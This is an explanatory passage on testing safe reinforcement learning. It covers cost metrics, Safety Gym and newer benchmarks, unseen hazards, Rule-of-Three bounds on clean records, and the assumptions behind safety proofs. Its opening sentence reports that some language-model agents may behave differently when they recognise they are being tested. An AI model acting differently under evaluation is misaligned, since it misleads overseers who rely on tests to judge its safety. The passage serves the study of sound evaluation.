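A language-model agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as some newer models may have done. Tests of robots do not have this problem, but testers still have to decide what to record, which hazards to include and how many trials to run. A poor choice on any of these can make a dangerous method look safe.

### What to record

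Testers should record harm during learning separately from harm by the finished policy, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Turchetta and colleagues' spacecraft agents rarely failed during training, when a teacher could rescue them, but afterwards they failed in about a tenth of their landings.

An average can also hide the worst run. Suppose two methods each train five robots, and testers add up the cost of the harm during each robot's training. These numbers are invented:

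| Training run | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 |
| 2 | 22 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 19 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 90 |
| **Average** | 20 | 20 |
| **Worst** | 22 | 90 |

If the costs represent scratches, the two methods are equally harmful. If any total above 50 means a wrecked robot, method B wrecked one of its five robots and method A wrecked none. Testers who had looked at only three of method B's runs would have had a 40% chance of missing the bad one, in which case they would have measured an average cost of 2 or 3.

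A reported "worst" cost can also be an average. Wendl and colleagues report the largest cost at any point in SOOPER's training, which is stricter than reporting the cost at the end. But unless they state otherwise, each of their measurements is averaged over 128 runs of the same policy, so one disastrous run could have little effect on the reported cost.

Testers also need to record how much performance the agent gave up, since a robot that never moves has a perfect safety record.

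### Safety Gym and cost during training

In 2019, researchers had no common way to compare methods. Some preferred methods whose learning curves had fewer spikes in cost, while others, including Saunders and colleagues, counted how often an agent entered a forbidden state. That November, OpenAI released a set of simulated tasks to standardise the comparison. Its aim, stated in the announcement *Safety Gym* (2019), was algorithms that are safe even while learning, such as one that lets a self-driving car learn to avoid accidents without having any.

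*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and in the paper's experiments the average cost per episode had to stay below 25.

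They measure the final policy's average reward and average cost, and add a third number for the whole of training:

cost rate = total cost during training / total steps during training

The cost rate counts all the agent's mistakes during training, including those in the first episodes. A cost of 25 in 1,000 steps is a rate of 0.025. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a training run could include 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet that rate. The measure is useful for comparing algorithms in simulation, but such a target would be unacceptable for a real helicopter.

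The table shows some of their results as percentages of PPO's, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost. The two Lagrangian methods penalize the agent for harm and adjust the penalty during training until the cost meets the limit. CPO is designed to keep every policy update within the limit.

| Method | Reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
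| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost most of the reward. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the limit but earned 0% of PPO's reward, so its safety was of little use. Ray and colleagues also point out that agents trained with standard methods that keep no memory or model of past events must keep experiencing harm to learn about it.

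The cost rate doesn't show how much cost varies between episodes. If one agent has a cost of 25 in every episode and another alternates between 0 and 50, both have a cost rate of 0.025, but the second is less stable and exceeds the limit in half of its episodes.

### Results from newer benchmarks

Researchers have extended Safety Gym. *GUARD* (2023) builds on its software so that others can add algorithms and tasks, and *HASARD* (2025) makes agents rely on camera images in tasks based on the video game *Doom*. Many papers now use Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the limit still at 25, the older methods PCPO and IPO earned more reward than the paper's own method but never found a policy within the limit.

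A limit of 25 unsafe steps is generous, so *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero and reports the probability of safety alongside the average cost. Its results table marks methods whose probability of safety is below 50%, which suggests that current methods are far from avoiding violations altogether. Gu, Yang and colleagues had warned in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a limit of zero can lead to very poor performance.

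In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison on a simulator up to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium. They trained seven safe-learning methods and plain PPO on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps per run and usually ten runs. A method "wins" a task if it earns the most reward among the methods whose final cost is below 25.

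| Method | Safe at the end of training | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| PPO, which ignores cost | 12% | 2 |

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the limit during training. Their measure, unlike the cost rate, counts only the excess:

violation = average over training of max(cost − limit, 0) / limit

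The agent that alternates between 0 and 50 now scores 0.5, and the steady agent scores 0. But an agent that always stays just below the limit also scores 0, even though it does harm in every episode. Tomilin and colleagues calculate the measure from periodic evaluations of the policy, whereas Ray and colleagues recommend counting all the agent's actual experience.

P3O won the most tasks, but it also exceeded the budget most during training. In a task where a humanoid has to keep below a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the budget itself. All four methods were within that task's budget at the end, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout. However, FOCOPS had barely learned the task, so staying within the budget was not much of an achievement.

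The comparison also shows how unreliable small tests are. With three training runs per method, the 95% margin of error averaged 40% of the score, and with five it averaged 22%. On two tasks, the margin was narrower after three runs than after 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores. Rankings can also depend on tuning. Changing one training setting unrelated to safety raised three methods' rewards on a box-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS.

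### Hazards the agent has not met before

In Safety Gym, the objects are in new places at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route, but it never meets a new kind of hazard. The standard CRAX tasks also train and test an agent on the same kinds of hazard. High scores on either benchmark therefore show that an agent can handle familiar hazards in new arrangements.

Safety Gym allows a harder test. The easier version of its goal task contains one vase that the robot can hit without penalty, while the harder version penalises contact with vases. An agent moved from the easier version to the harder one has to unlearn that hitting a vase is harmless. Ray and colleagues recommended experiments of this kind but left them to future work.

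*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with obstacles in unfamiliar places. The paper argues that many tests of generalisation are too easy. For example, an agent trained with goals on the black squares of a chessboard can reach a goal on a white square by combining what it has learned. The paper instead places obstacles and goals mostly near the centre of the map during training and mostly near the edge during testing. The agent cannot see the obstacles, so it has to learn where they are by hitting them.

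Tests of the SCARED method record the cost of every episode while the agent adapts, and the highest cost of any episode. The agent adapts by using its record of earlier episodes, without changing its network. It kept nearly all episodes within the chosen cost budget. This is good evidence for settings where obstacles appear in new places, but the agent can learn from collisions only because each one does little harm.

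Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, test agents on a change that is harder to see. The agents recommend insulin and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each agent trains on one patient, then advises others whose bodies respond differently in ways it cannot directly observe. As with the car on the wet floor, the same action has a different result in what looks like the same state.

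One of the eight algorithms did badly with all patients. The other seven kept the training patient's blood sugar in the healthy range 83% to 89% of the time, above the target of 80%, but with new patients all seven fell to between 74% and 78%.

A benchmark can include only hazards its designers have thought of, because they have to program how each one is scored. They can leave some of these hazards out of the agent's training, which tests whether the agent can cope with surprises but not whether the designers have missed a hazard.

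### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this the Rule of Three and describe it as very accurate when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases. The table uses the exact formula:

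| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

At ten minutes each, 3 million test flights would take one helicopter 57 years of continuous flying. A thousand helicopters could finish in three weeks, but only if none of them crashed. With a single failure in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% would take about 470 trials instead of 300.

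Trials used to estimate an accident rate have to be independent, so a thousand steps of one flight do not count as a thousand trials. To measure whether learning itself is safe, each trial has to be a complete training run by a new agent. A method that caused no accidents in ten such runs could still cause one in a quarter of all runs.

Choosing a method after seeing the results weakens the evidence further. If developers test 20 methods 300 times each, and every method fails 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have no failures.

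Earlier knowledge can reduce the number of real trials needed. If simulations and experience with similar machines justify as much confidence as 200 clean trials, another 100 real ones bring the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1%. Someone then has to justify the figure of 200, which is difficult if the simulator may have left something out.

### When the trials come from the wrong conditions

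The Rule of Three applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose a robot has 300 clean trips on dry floors, but 5% of its trips in use will be on wet ones. The trials do not limit the failure rate on wet floors, which could be 100%. The bound on the overall rate is therefore

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

Three million dry trips would reduce this only to about 5%. Even if testers chose their trials at random from real use, they might still miss rare conditions. A condition that affects one trip in a thousand has a 74% chance of being absent from 300 trips.

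Exploration makes safety harder to measure because evidence from one policy may not apply to the next, as with conformal prediction. To keep the statistics valid, testers would have to freeze the policy and test it again after every substantial change. Even then, they would need trials in the new states before anyone knows whether the agent can enter them safely.

### Whether a proof can replace trials

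One reply is that a proof makes millions of trials unnecessary. Unlike a count of failures, a theorem can cover every state that satisfies its assumptions, including states the agent has never visited, and it can cover a policy that keeps changing.

A safety proof depends on assumptions about the real world, and people have to test those too. SOOPER's proof, for example, assumes known Lipschitz constants, a calibrated model and a safe fallback policy. A steep change in recorded data can show that an assumed Lipschitz constant is too low, but recordings can't confirm that it is high enough everywhere. Testers can check calibration only where they have data. They can test the fallback by letting it take over, but 300 successful takeovers are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%. If the fallback has to take over once in every flight, those tests are evidence only that it will fail on fewer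 than about one flight in a hundred, even if the theorem's bound is one in a million.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) proves that a policy will stay safe in its original task after an update, provided someone has supplied a function that labels the unsafe actions in every state. The guarantee does not cover hazards that the labels omit.

Proofs do make testing easier in one respect, because testers can often check an assumption without causing harm. Kwon and colleagues use a shield that predicts a patient's blood sugar for each possible action. Levels below 70 milligrams per decilitre are dangerous, so the shield objects to any action whose prediction falls below 80. They prove that

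if P(the prediction is never more than 10 too high) ≥ 1 − α, then P(blood sugar stays at 70 or above) ≥ 1 − α

for any action the shield allows. Testers can compare predictions with outcomes while patients are well, and learn something from every comparison. The shield increased the time in the healthy range by up to 14 percentage points. However, Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress may make the predictions wrong.

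Testers also have to check that the program matches the theorem. The theorem does not cover two choices made in the experiments: the shield made risky actions less likely but did not forbid them, and it stopped checking predictions when blood sugar was between 60 and 80.

An untested assumption can be badly wrong even in familiar conditions. One such assumption is that robot policies will stay within set position limits if all their training demonstrations did. In *ActSafeGuard* (2026), one policy trained this way stayed within the limits in just 51% of its steps, and another in 23%.

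### Evidence for each meaning of "reliable"

The four promises that designers make about safe exploration call for different evidence:

| Promise | Evidence that trials can provide |
|---|---|
| No violation ever | One violation disproves it, but no number of clean trials can prove it |
| No violation with probability at least 1 − δ | About 3/δ clean, independent runs, each covering the whole promised period |
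| Expected cost within a budget | An average over many runs, with a margin for error |
| Performance close to a teacher's | Results for the agent and the teacher in the same conditions |

Only a proof can support the first promise, and then only as far as its assumptions hold.

The budget looks easier to test because an agent can keep within it without a clean record. But a few very harmful runs can dominate the average. If the cost of a run always lies between 0 and C, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says, with 95% confidence, that

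true average ≤ measured average + C × √(3 / 2n)

In Safety Gym, C is 1,000. If an agent's measured average is 15, testers need about 15,000 episodes to establish that the true average is below 25. With 128 episodes, the margin is 108, several times the limit. This is a worst-case margin, and a test can be much shorter if there is good reason to think extreme costs are impossible.

To compare an agent with its teacher, testers need to measure how much harm the teacher causes, since it may be unsafe too. They also need conditions in which both can perform the task. If the agent reaches a kind of state its teacher has never handled, testers have no record of the teacher's performance to use for comparison.
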